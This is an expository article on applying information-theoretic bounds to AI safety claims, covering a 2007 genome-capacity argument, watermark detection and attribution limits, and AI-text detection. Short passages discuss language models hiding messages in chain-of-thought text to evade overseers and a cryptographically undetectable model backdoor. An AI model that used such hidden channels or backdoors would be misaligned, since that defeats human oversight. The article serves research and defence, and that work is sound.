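# Using information-theoretic bounds to check claims in AI safety research

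## What an information bound is and how to test a claim with one

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much information a message can carry and how much of it a receiver can recover. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to find the limits of communication systems such as telephone lines, and statisticians and computer scientists later applied its methods to estimation and machine learning. It is often used to prove bounds. An information bound is a proof that no method can get more than a certain number of bits through a given medium or out of a given set of data. The proof covers even methods that nobody has invented yet, which a long record of failed attempts could not do.

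Several disputes in AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, depend on amounts of information, even when nobody states them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has asked mathematicians to work out these amounts. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a page of AISI's research agenda, lists open problems such as how much information a model could hide in natural language. AISI invites both working protocols and proofs that some kinds of oversight are impossible.

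Most of these disputes concern language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that someone with a key can recognize the output. A common method slightly biases the model's choice of tokens in a way that readers do not notice but a detector can detect by counting.

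A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Overseers can read it for signs of trouble, unless the model hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography.

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove certain knowledge or the influence of certain data. The hard part is distinguishing a model that has lost the knowledge from one that has only stopped showing it.

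For each token, a network computes a list of numbers at each layer, called an activation vector. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of these vectors. Researchers often report more features than the vector has entries, so it matters how many features can fit in that space.

### The quantities

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. An outcome with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, the same as three coin flips all coming up heads. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that might happen:

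H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Suppose a model gives four candidate tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the entropy of the choice is 1.75 bits. If the model instead gave one token a probability of 99% and a single alternative 1%, the entropy would fall to 0.08 bits, but the alternative would still have a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that observing one thing reveals, on average, about another:

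I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X for someone who knows Y. If you draw a card at random from eight cards numbered 1 to 8, its entropy is 3 bits. If a friend who sees it tells you the number is odd, four cards remain possible and the entropy falls to 2 bits, so the remark gave you 1 bit of information about the card.

Channel capacity is the highest rate at which one can send bits through a noisy medium with as few errors as one likes. For a simple channel, it equals the largest value of I(X;Y) that any choice of input can produce. A line that flips each binary digit with probability f has a capacity of 1 − h(f) bits per digit, where h(f) is the entropy of an event with probability f. The capacity is 0.53 bits per digit when 10% of digits are flipped and 0.029 when 40% are. The difference between the two halves of Shannon's capacity theorem matters whenever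 someone cites a limit. The converse proves that no scheme can beat the limit, and the construction shows that some scheme reaches it.

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing data without new input cannot add information about its source. If someone computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

If two of the 10% lines are connected end to end, 18% of the digits arrive flipped, and the capacity falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits per digit. No equipment at the receiving end can raise it back to 0.53.

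Two further quantities measure how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are, which is what matters to anyone who must decide where a sample came from. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1. If one of the two is picked with equal probability and flipped once, the best possible guess about which coin was flipped will be right with probability (1 + TV)/2, or 55%.

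The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of a log ratio:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence of the 60% coin from the fair one is 0.029 bits. Unlike total variation, KL divergence adds up over independent samples, so 25 flips give 0.73 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of 0.35 × D, where D is the KL divergence in bits. After 25 flips the total variation is therefore at most about 0.5, so no test can tell the two coins apart more than about 75% of the time.

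### One check in full

Someone picks one of 1,000 equally likely items, and an instrument gives a reading that carries 5 bits of mutual information about which item they picked. How often can anyone name the item from the reading?

The tool is an inequality that Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest and arguably the most versatile way to prove that a statistical task is impossible. For M equally likely items, with information measured in bits, it reads:

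P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

The reading reduces the uncertainty from log₂ M bits to log₂ M − I. Suppose a helper who sees the guess then resolves the remaining uncertainty. The helper needs at most 1 bit to tell us whether the guess is wrong and, only when it is wrong, at most log₂ M more bits to name the right item. So log₂ M − I is at most 1 + P(error) × log₂ M, and rearranging gives the inequality.

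For 1,000 items, log₂ M is 9.97, so the probability of naming the wrong item is at least 1 − 6/9.97 = 0.398, or about 40%. By the data processing inequality, no later analysis of the same reading can lower this bound.

A 40% failure rate is attainable if the instrument shows the right item 60% of the time and otherwise shows one of the other 999 at random. Its reading then carries 5.01 bits. An instrument that sorts the shelf into 32 groups of about 31 items and reports the group also provides about 5 bits, but the best guess from its report is right only 32 times in 1,000. Both instruments satisfy the inequality, so the bit count alone is not enough to tell which kind one has.

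The floor on the failure rate also depends on what counts as success. Scarlett and Cevher cover variants for approximate answers. If a shortlist of ten items that includes the right one counts as success, the relevant quantity becomes log₂(1,000/10) = 6.64 bits, and the floor drops from 40% to about 10%.

### The procedure and the verdicts

Checking a published claim follows the same course:

1. Say what carries the information: a page of text, a file of weights, an activation vector.
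2. Say what the claim needs in bits.
3. Find the ceiling, meaning the most bits the carrier can hold or deliver.
4. Compare the two.
5. Check that the assumptions behind the ceiling hold in the case at hand.

Working out how many bits a task needs usually takes the most thought, because few claims are stated in bits. Scarlett and Cevher describe the standard method, which is to choose a set of possibilities that anyone who could do the claimed task could tell apart, then calculate how many bits that takes. They add that people often regard choosing the set as something of an art. The shelf task already has this form. Solving Fano's inequality for the information shows that a 90% success rate needs at least 0.9 × 9.97 − 1, or about 8 bits.

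A claim that exceeds the bound cannot be true if the bound's assumptions hold. For example, a seller might promise to name the item 90% of the time from the 5-bit reading, but that would require 8 bits.

A claim overreads the bound if it infers more than the bound proves. One example is the claim that buyers can expect to be right 60% of the time because the reading carries 5 bits. The bound shows only that they can be right at most 60% of the time. The group-sorting instrument also gives 5 bits but is right only 3% of the time.

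A claim is within the bound if the bound allows it. A seller who promises 50% may or may not be honest, and only testing the instrument will settle it. This is the weakest of the three verdicts and probably the easiest to overstate, because "theory permits it" sounds much like "it works".

Checking the assumptions can overturn any of these. If one item on the shelf makes up 70% of picks, a person can be right 70% of the time by always guessing it, without looking at the instrument, and the 40% floor does not apply. The ceiling may also be uncertain. One can compute the mutual information exactly for a simple noisy line, but for a trained network one generally has to estimate it from samples, which has its own limits.

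### How a bound can mislead

Some limits, including capacity, hold only as lengths grow. Suppose each bit is sent three times over the line that flips 10% of its digits, and the receiver takes the majority. The rate is one third of a bit per digit, well below the capacity of 0.53, yet 2.8% of the bits still arrive wrong. Other codes at the same rate can make the error rate as low as one likes, but they work on blocks of hundreds or thousands of digits, so a short message can't use them.

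Theorists also tend to state limits as orders of growth, leaving out the constants. A test that needs "on the order of 1/ε²" samples to detect a bias of size ε might need 100 samples for a bias of 0.1, or it might need 5,000, depending on the constant. Anyone who wants to know whether a paragraph is long enough for the test has to find the constant in the proof.

A subtler problem is that the basic quantities don't account for computing power. If a message with 10,000 bits of entropy is encrypted with a 128-bit key, the encrypted text carries at least 9,872 bits of information about the message, because the key is the only other thing needed to recover it. Yet in practice, with a good cipher, an eavesdropper learns nothing. Decryption adds no information, as the data processing inequality requires, but it makes the information usable. Safety claims are often about whether information is usable.

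AISI lists cases where limited computing power constrains the examiner and others where it may constrain the model. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, in a way that no efficient test can detect. The guarantee assumes that a mathematical problem called learning with errors is hard to solve, and the network needs a special algebraic structure. An examiner with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor. With steganography, the limit may apply to the model instead. Cryptographically strong methods usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has for its internal computation, so a text might have room for hidden bits that the model cannot put there.

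The last problem is that a theorem can be correct but not apply to the situation in question. This is the hardest problem to spot from the mathematics, since every line of the proof may be sound. A 2007 argument about evolution is a good case to study because its author tested it, published the failure, and left the whole discussion available.

### The speed limit of natural selection

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) estimates how much meaningful information a mammal's genome can hold. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has picked 1 possibility in 8, which is 3 bits. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, shared by the entire gene pool. Copying introduces about one error per 10⁸ DNA bases per generation. At equilibrium, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying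 introduces them, which Yudkowsky summarized as "one mutation, one death". One bit of selection per generation can therefore maintain about 10⁸ bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base. The human genome has some 3 billion bases, so nearly all of it would have to be junk.

Yudkowsky then wrote a small simulation to confirm the result, but it contradicted it. Each pair of parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. With a mutation probability of 0.1, the population retained about 20 bits, though the argument allowed only 10. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried mutation rates from 3% to 14% on a population of 1,000 with genomes of 1,000 bits. The amount of information retained scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, rather than the inverse, as the argument implied. At a rate of 0.5%, the population retained about 947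 of the 1,000 bits, while the original rule would permit only about 200.

Another commenter switched off sexual reproduction in the program. The population then kept 6 bits at a mutation rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025. Halving the rate roughly doubled the information, as Yudkowsky had reasoned, though the amounts were about 0.6 times those predicted. So the scaling was right for asexual organisms but not for those that mix their genes, as mammals do.

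David MacKay, a physicist who wrote a well-known textbook on information theory, had already explained why. According to commenters under Yudkowsky's post, MacKay modelled an organism as a string of good and bad genes, with fitness depending on the number of good ones. Mutation makes offspring worse than their parents on average. Recombination, the shuffling of two parents' genes, doesn't change the average but makes offspring vary around it. For a genome of G genes, that spread is proportional to √G. Removing the worse half of the population therefore eliminates a number of bad genes per individual proportional to √G, rather than the fixed number implied by "one mutation, one death". Mutation at rate m per gene adds up to about mG bad genes. The two balance when G is around 1/m². Ignoring constants, an error rate of 10⁻⁸ gives 10¹⁶ bases, far more than any mammal has.

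A comment under the post illustrates how one bit of selection could repair so much. Alice faces an exam of 100 true-or-false questions and knows nothing. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer to every question, her expected score rises to about 54. (The comment gives 55 because it uses the standard deviation as the average gain.) Either way, Alice receives only one bit about the key, so right answers and bits of information are different units. Good genes and bits of selection are different units too, but Yudkowsky's calculation exchanged them one for one.

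Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, pointed out in the comments that the argument also assumes a genome without an error-correcting code. With such a code, a genome could in principle protect far more than 10⁸ bases at the same error rate. Aaronson thought it unlikely that natural selection could use one, so this assumption probably matters less for biology than the argument's omission of recombination.

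Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the post and advised readers to cite only the older biological arguments, not the calculation. He withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but not the general belief that evolution has some speed limit.

Later work has also revised that limit. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) measured genetic information as the KL divergence between how populations look under selection and how they would look by chance alone. They proved that the gain per generation is at most k × N × C, where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 where selection acts on both parents, and C is the cost of selection. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce, and it is 1 bit when half the population leaves no offspring and the rest share the next generation equally. This ceiling is about N times higher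 than the limits derived by Motoo Kimura in 1961 and R. P. Worden in 1995. Those derivations left out chance, which Hledík and colleagues explain corresponds to selection so strong that a gene takes over in a single generation. In that extreme case, each bit of cost does yield only one bit of information. Weak selection on many genes at once yields much more. In their simulation of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes each, selection maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation, or about 71,000 bits per unit of cost. Their formula for strong selection gives about 1,400 at the same mutation rate.

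Yudkowsky therefore read too much into the bound when he arrived at 25 megabytes. The bound limits how fast selection acts. It was derived for a population in which chance plays no role and applied as if each death removed one mutation, so it does not yield a cap on the genome of a species that recombines. The older limits still largely apply to organisms that do not recombine. Hledík and colleagues cite a proof by Watkins that such populations can maintain no more than the order of ln(N)/m bits, whatever the cost of selection.

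The comments also criticized the assumptions of MacKay's model, which scores every organism by its distance from one ideal genome and assumes random mating. Real genes interact, and Hledík and colleagues note that recombination can be a disadvantage where adaptation depends on particular combinations of genes. They regard the amount of information a real genome can maintain as an open problem. Under their upper bound on the rate of gain, selection could accumulate 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in about a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, since some of the selection was probably strong and therefore less efficient, and selection that changes direction reverses earlier gains.

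## How much text a watermark detector needs

A developer who watermarks a language model gives the model's software and the detector the same secret key. The software turns the key, usually together with the last few tokens, into numbers that look random to anyone without the key, and uses them to influence which token comes next. The finished text therefore depends on the key, unlike text written without it. The detector tests whether a text is independent of the key's numbers, so it doesn't need to recognize machine-like prose.

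### Two ways to tie text to a key

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the green-list method in 2023. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as colouring half of the vocabulary green at each step and tilting the choice of token toward green. The detector counts the green tokens, which make up about half of text written without the key and a larger share of watermarked text.

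Scott Aaronson designed the Gumbel method while on leave at OpenAI. The key gives every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Averaged over keys, this rule picks each token exactly as often as the unmarked model would, so the method is distortion-free. The watermark is detectable because the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers. A chosen token's number averages 1/(1 + p), compared with 0.5 in text written without the key. That average is 0.89 for a token with a probability of 1/8 but only 0.5025 for one with a probability of 99%, so a token the model was almost sure to write anyway provides almost no evidence of the watermark.

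Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI never deployed the method, partly because it feared losing customers. Google DeepMind uses a very similar method in its Gemini models, as part of a system called SynthID.

### The lowest possible miss rate

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, worked out how well any such scheme can do. Let Q(x) be the probability that the unmarked model writes the text x. Let α be the highest false positive rate the developer accepts, in the worst case: whatever a human writes, the chance of a false alarm must not exceed α. For a distortion-free watermark,

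miss rate ≥ Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0)

where the sum runs over all possible texts.

Some human might write exactly the text x, so the keys for which the detector flags x can make up at most a share α of all keys. The probability that the model writes x together with one of those keys is therefore at most α, however often it writes x. Any part of Q(x) above α goes undetected.

Suppose the false positive rate α is 1% and the model answers a question with "yes" or "no", each half the time. Each of the two answers contributes 0.49 to the sum, so the detector misses at least 98% of the answers. The lower bound on the miss rate falls to zero once there are 100 equally likely texts, which is 6.64 bits. With 20 evenly random bits, there are about a million equally likely texts, and the bound is zero even at a false positive rate of one in a million.

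| Output, with α = 1% | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no", evenly | 98% |
| A fact in one of three wordings (70%, 20%, 10%) | 97% |
| A famous quotation, reproduced exactly 95% of the time | 94% |
| 4 evenly random bits | 84% |
| 100 tokens, each 99% predictable with one alternative | 36% |
| 20 evenly random bits | 0% |

The row with 100 predictable tokens shows why counting bits of entropy isn't enough. That text has 8.1 bits of entropy, more than the 6.64 that suffice when all texts are equally likely. But 37% of the time the model picks the likely token at every step, and the resulting text has a surprisal of only 1.4 bits. It takes about 390 such tokens to bring the floor down to 1%. The floor depends on whether individual texts reach a surprisal of log₂(1/α), and many can fall short even when the average doesn't. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (2023)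 therefore defines the number of tokens a distortion-free scheme needs by the worst case among all models with at least a given entropy per token.

He et al. also show that the floor can be reached. In their toy example, the model writes a, b or c with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The key supplies a number between 0 and 1. The software writes a if the number is below 1/4, b if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and c if it is between 1/2 and 2/3. Above 2/3, it writes a or b in the proportions that restore their original probabilities. The detector flags a text only if the number lies in that text's interval below 2/3, so it misses one third of the marked outputs, which is exactly the floor.

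This mathematical construction is still some way from a product. The detector in the example has to know the model's probabilities for whole texts. A second construction by He and colleagues has a simpler detector, but its shared random numbers have to be tailored to the model's probabilities. Real generators work token by token. An earlier conference paper by the group, *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (2024), gives a token-by-token scheme and proves that its miss rate falls exponentially with text length.

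The floor above also depends on the worst-case rule. It would not apply if a developer limited false alarms only on average over ordinary human writing, because the detector could then flag some wordings that people hardly ever use. But that detector would be responding to an odd style rather than a key.

### What distortion buys

The minimum miss rate can fall if the developer lets the watermark change the model's probabilities. He et al. prove that changing the distribution by a total variation distance of ε lowers this minimum by at most ε. For the yes/no question, an ε of 0.1 lowers it from 98% to 88% at best, and only if the model may use other wordings. If the model must answer with exactly "yes" or "no", distortion doesn't help, because any probability taken from one answer goes to the other. Lowering the minimum to zero takes an ε of 0.98, which means the model would answer with a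 plain "yes" or "no" only 2% of the time.

For longer texts, it is easier to limit the distortion per token. If each token's probabilities may deviate from the original by a KL divergence of up to Δ, detection requires on the order of 1/Δ tokens, a result that Li and colleagues take from earlier work. The constant has a lower limit because reducing a text to a verdict can't increase the KL divergence between marked and unmarked text. If a detector catches 99% of marked texts and flags 1% of unmarked ones, its verdicts on the two kinds of text have a KL divergence of 6.5 bits. The texts themselves must diverge by at least that much, which takes at least 6.5/Δ tokens, with Δ in bits.

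*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) gives an approximate formula for what a green-list watermark spends. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and the software multiplies the odds of green tokens by e^δ, then

Δ = δg − ln(1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

where g is the resulting probability of a green token. (The formula gives Δ in natural units; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.) With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, 88% of tokens come out green and the cost is 0.47 bits per token. No detector can then reach 99% and 1% with fewer than 14 tokens, and simply counting green tokens takes about 30. With a gentler δ of 0.5, only 62% of tokens are green and the cost is 0.044 bits. The minimum rises to about 150 tokens, and the counting test needs about 350.

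A single strongly watermarked paragraph can therefore be enough. These figures assume that about half of the model's probability falls on green tokens at every step, which is not true when one token is much more likely than the rest. If the model gives one token a 99% probability at each step and a single alternative the remaining 1%, the same strong bias of δ = 2 yields only 51.7% green tokens, and the counting test needs about 19,000 tokens.

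The 1/Δ rule doesn't limit distortion-free methods in the same way. These methods match the original probabilities only on average over keys, and the output for any one key may be far from them. With the Gumbel method, the key and the prompt determine the text, so the divergence for a given key is the surprisal of the text. The amount of text a detector needs then depends on entropy instead of a distortion budget.

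### Code, quotations and short answers

Predictable text is hard to watermark. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) reports that green-list watermarks worked poorly on computer code, where the syntax often dictates the next token, and that one group got better results by marking only tokens above an entropy threshold. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) notes that watermarking a token becomes impossible as its probability approaches 1. Better design makes fuller use of whatever randomness the text has. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) treats the scores that a detector assigns to tokens as an error-correcting code and looks for the code with the best separation. But for scores of 0 or 1, the guaranteed signal per token is still proportional to 1 − λ, where λ is the highest probability any token may have, so the signal at λ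 = 0.99 is a fiftieth of the signal at λ = 0.5.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) appears at first to contradict this. It studies watermarks that survive some editing and that no efficient program can notice without the key. Earlier schemes with both properties needed either entropy per token that grew with the size of the vocabulary or strong assumptions about the model's output. The new scheme needs only one bit of entropy per token, whatever the vocabulary size, and only for a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch. Its guarantee covers random substitutions of just under half of the tokens, and assumes that learning parity with noise, which amounts to recovering hidden bits from noisy sums, is very hard.

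This is consistent with the floor, because a thousand tokens with one bit each carry 1,000 bits, far more than detection requires. "Low entropy" here means low entropy per token, so the text still has to be long. The informal statements of the theorems don't include the required length, so we can't tell from them whether a given 200-token answer qualifies. An older scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir works with even less entropy per token, but it needs a large block of the text to stay unchanged.

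Long quotations are no easier to detect than short ones. If a model reproduces a famous speech word for word 95% of the time, a detector for a distortion-free watermark misses at least 94% of the copies, whether the speech has 30 words or 3,000. Detection also fails on short factual answers, because they have few natural wordings. Code leaves some freedom in variable names, comments and the order of functions, so a long program may carry a detectable watermark, but a ten-line function doesn't. In all these cases, a negative result is weak evidence of who wrote the text.

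The bound rules out any claim that a watermark can reliably mark single yes/no answers with no distortion and few false alarms. Aaronson's claim that the Gumbel method can identify a document with more than 99.9% confidence is consistent with the bound. A false positive rate of one in 1,000 requires about 10 bits of entropy, and an ordinary essay has many times that. Aaronson also says that the method needs a model with many possible outputs.

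### Detection without a watermark

Many models carry no watermark, or none that outsiders can check. A detector then has to rely on differences between the way models and people write. In March 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on this kind of detection. They measured a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With TV for the total variation distance between AI and human texts, they proved that

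AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

In the proof, the share of AI texts a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The formula is the area under the line that plots the best possible catch rate against the false positive rate. If TV is 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.595, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% catches at most 11% of AI texts. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

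The theorem is correct, but Sadasivan and colleagues also wrote that their results indicate "the impossibility of developing reliable detectors in practical scenarios". That conclusion requires TV to become small as models improve, which the theorem doesn't prove. To support it, they compared human web text with four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that the distance shrank as the model grew. However, they nearly always had to simplify the calculation, and did so here by merging the whole vocabulary into five groups of tokens. Merging can only reduce the distance, by the same logic as the data processing inequality, so they measured a lower limit on TV. A lower limit can fall even when the true distance doesn't.

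Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied within weeks in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, pointing out that a detector often has more than one sample, such as all the posts from a social media account. If the two sources differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of n independent samples from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. If the distance for a single sample is δ, they put the number of samples needed on the order of 1/δ².

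The number of samples needed depends on how the sources differ, and it is of order 1/δ² in hard cases but not in every case. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, a distance δ of 0.1, takes about 530 flips if both error rates are to be 1%. If 10% of an AI's posts contain something no human would write and the rest are just like human posts, the distance is again 0.1, but 44 posts are enough.

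In one experiment, a classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. The experiment used old models and a simple classifier, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact figures.

The two theorems are consistent. Sadasivan and colleagues defined TV over whole texts, so a longer text can have a larger TV and therefore a higher upper bound on detector performance. Chakraborty and colleagues described how TV grows with more text. Their reply is more useful to someone judging an account with hundreds of posts than to a teacher with one essay, because an essay has a limited number of sentences and they aren't independent.

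The bound caps a detector's performance at a level that depends on TV. It doesn't show that TV is small, so it doesn't prove that reliable detection is impossible. The theorem shows only that some number of samples would be enough for a detector that knows both sources perfectly. The claim that detection is nearly always possible therefore goes too far if it means that the available text will be enough.

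### Where detection stands in 2026

The inequality behind Sadasivan's bound also gives a lower bound on TV, which must be at least the share of AI texts a detector catches minus its false positive rate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a plain instruction, caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the study's authors, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. On texts like these, TV is therefore about 0.97 or more. Models have also become better detectors as they have improved. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The prediction that improving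 models would make detection hopeless has not come true so far, at least for unedited text.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also reports a low false positive rate. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, but it caught only 71% of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark.

Detectors can still fail badly when a new model appears. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts and trained detectors on the results, allowing 1% false positives. Detectors trained on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4% of them, so its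 text did differ detectably from human text, in ways the older detectors had not been trained to recognize. A detector's failure is therefore weak evidence that TV is small.

Commercial products have the same weakness. Pangram 3.3.2, since retired, flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts in that study but passed 80% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites as human. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that the earlier Pangram 3.2 passed 66% of abstracts by GPT-5.4 as human shortly after that model's release, and that an update in May 2026 improved the result considerably. Nakajima and Mizuno caught nearly every rewrite by running 23 detectors side by side, one for each version, but this combination falsely flagged 12% of the human abstracts.

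Mixed authorship is even harder to detect, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI text. Desai and colleagues label a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, even if the edit changed only about 2% of the words. On such mixed texts, the best model's accuracy fell to 81%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and its competitor GPTZero rarely gave the label "AI" to essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

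## How many bits a watermark can carry

Detection only determines whether a text carries a watermark. Li and colleagues distinguish three more ambitious tasks. Attribution identifies which of N users had the model write the text. Extraction recovers a payload, such as a model version or a date. Localization finds which part of a longer text carries the watermark.

### The information profile

Call the secret S. It can be a user's number, a payload, or both. For each position t in the text, Li and colleagues define

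ν(t) = I(S; Xₜ | X₁ … Xₜ₋₁)

A text's information profile lists how many bits each token adds about the secret, for a decoder that holds the keys and has read the earlier tokens. The profile adds up to I(S;X), the mutual information between the secret and the full text, and by the data processing inequality no decoder can recover more than that. Attribution and extraction draw on the same total. Naming one of a billion users takes 30 bits and a 32-bit payload takes 32 more, so a text whose profile adds up to 50 bits can't reliably carry both. Localization depends on where in the text the bits are.

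The maximum number of bits a watermark can carry depends on how the developer protects the quality of the text. If each token's probabilities may deviate from the model's by a KL divergence of at most Δ bits, then n tokens carry at most nΔ bits about the secret. A distortion-free watermark doesn't limit this deviation for each key, but a text can't carry more bits than its entropy. The limit is therefore nh bits, where h is the entropy rate, the average entropy per token over a long text.

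### The cost of naming a user

Suppose each of N users has a random key, and the key and the prompt together determine the text, as in the Gumbel method. The decoder has the model's probabilities and every key, so it can check which keys would have produced exactly that text.

The real author's key always matches. An innocent user's key also produces one text, and the chance that it matches the author's text is the probability the model gives that text. So the decoder names a user only if the text's surprisal exceeds log₂(N/δ) bits. Any text that passes has a probability below δ/N, which keeps each innocent user's risk of a false accusation below δ/N and the risk that any of them is accused below δ.

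The author's text has to pass the same threshold. A long text of n tokens has a surprisal of about nh bits, so attribution takes about

n = (log₂ N + log₂(1/δ)) / h

tokens. For a billion users and a δ of one in a million, the two terms are 29.9 and 19.9 bits. That makes about 50 tokens at 1 bit per token and about 500 at 0.1. Extraction follows the same formula, with one key for each possible message.

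| Task, with a false alarm risk of one in a million | Bits | Tokens at 1 bit each | Tokens at 0.1 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the mark | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Name one of 1,000 users | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Name one of a billion users | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Recover a 32-bit payload | 52 | 52 | 520 |
| Recover a 1,024-bit payload | 1,044 | 1,044 | 10,440 |

Because n tokens can carry at most nh bits, Fano's inequality implies that any scheme needs at least about log₂ N / h tokens for reliable attribution, which is 30 of the 50 in the example. The other 20 are used to meet the guarantee to innocent users.

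Average entropy can be misleading here, as it is for detection. Li and colleagues give the example of a source that outputs only zeros with probability one half and random bits otherwise. It averages half a bit per token, but an all-zero output can't identify anyone, however long it is. A chatbot that answers many requests with the same stock refusal has this problem.

An alternative is to name any user whose key matches, without a threshold. The expected number of innocent matches is then (N − 1) × 2^(−n·r₂), where r₂ is the collision entropy, a measure of how rarely two independent draws coincide. Bringing that number below one takes h/r₂ times as much text as the threshold rule needs, and this ratio is at least 1 because r₂ is never larger than h. For a coin that lands heads 10% of the time and 2³² users, it takes 112 flips instead of 68. The expected number is high mainly because of rare,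 unusually predictable texts, for which the threshold rule names nobody.

Li and colleagues measured h/r₂ on three small language models and found 1.61 for GPT-2, 1.60 for Pythia-410M and 1.57 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The entropy varied more, from 5.5 bits per token for GPT-2 to 3.4 for Qwen2.5. At those rates, 9 to 15 tokens would identify one of a billion users. More capable models tend to be more predictable, so a current assistant would probably need more tokens.

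All of this assumes unedited text. The decoder compares the text with each key token by token, so a single changed word breaks the match. Li and colleagues leave open whether attribution that tolerates edits can be as efficient. The decoder also has to try every key, which is feasible for a billion users but not for the 2^1,024 messages in the last row of the table.

### Detectable but anonymous text

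For watermarks with a distortion budget, Fano's inequality becomes

P(error) ≥ 1 − (nΔ + 1)/log₂ N

The strong green-list watermark from the previous section uses 0.47 bits per token, and a counting test detects it in about 30 tokens. At the same rate, any watermark needs at least 55 tokens to identify one user among a billion correctly 90% of the time. With only 30 tokens, at least half of all attributions would be wrong. The weaker version, which uses 0.044 bits per token, can be detected in about 350 tokens, but identifying the user takes at least 590.

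Between those lengths, a detector can show that a text is machine-made, up to its false positive rate, but nobody can reliably say who generated it. The range widens in proportion to log N, because adding users doesn't make detection harder. This holds only if the detector can recognize the mark without knowing whose key made it. If every user's key produces an unrelated pattern, the patterns may cancel out on average, and the detector has to try all the keys.

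Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with a green-list watermark that made 62% of tokens green under the right key and 25% under any other. Detection levelled off by about 28 tokens regardless of the number of users. The length at which half of the attributions were correct rose by 2.3 tokens each time the number of users doubled, from 16 tokens for 256 users to 61 for 268 million. By these measures, which aren't equally strict, attribution needed more text than detection only above roughly 10,000 users. In a simulation with a much weaker watermark and 4,096 users, 99% of watermarked texts were detected at 1,400 tokens, but attribution was correct only 28% of the time.

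### Finding the marked part

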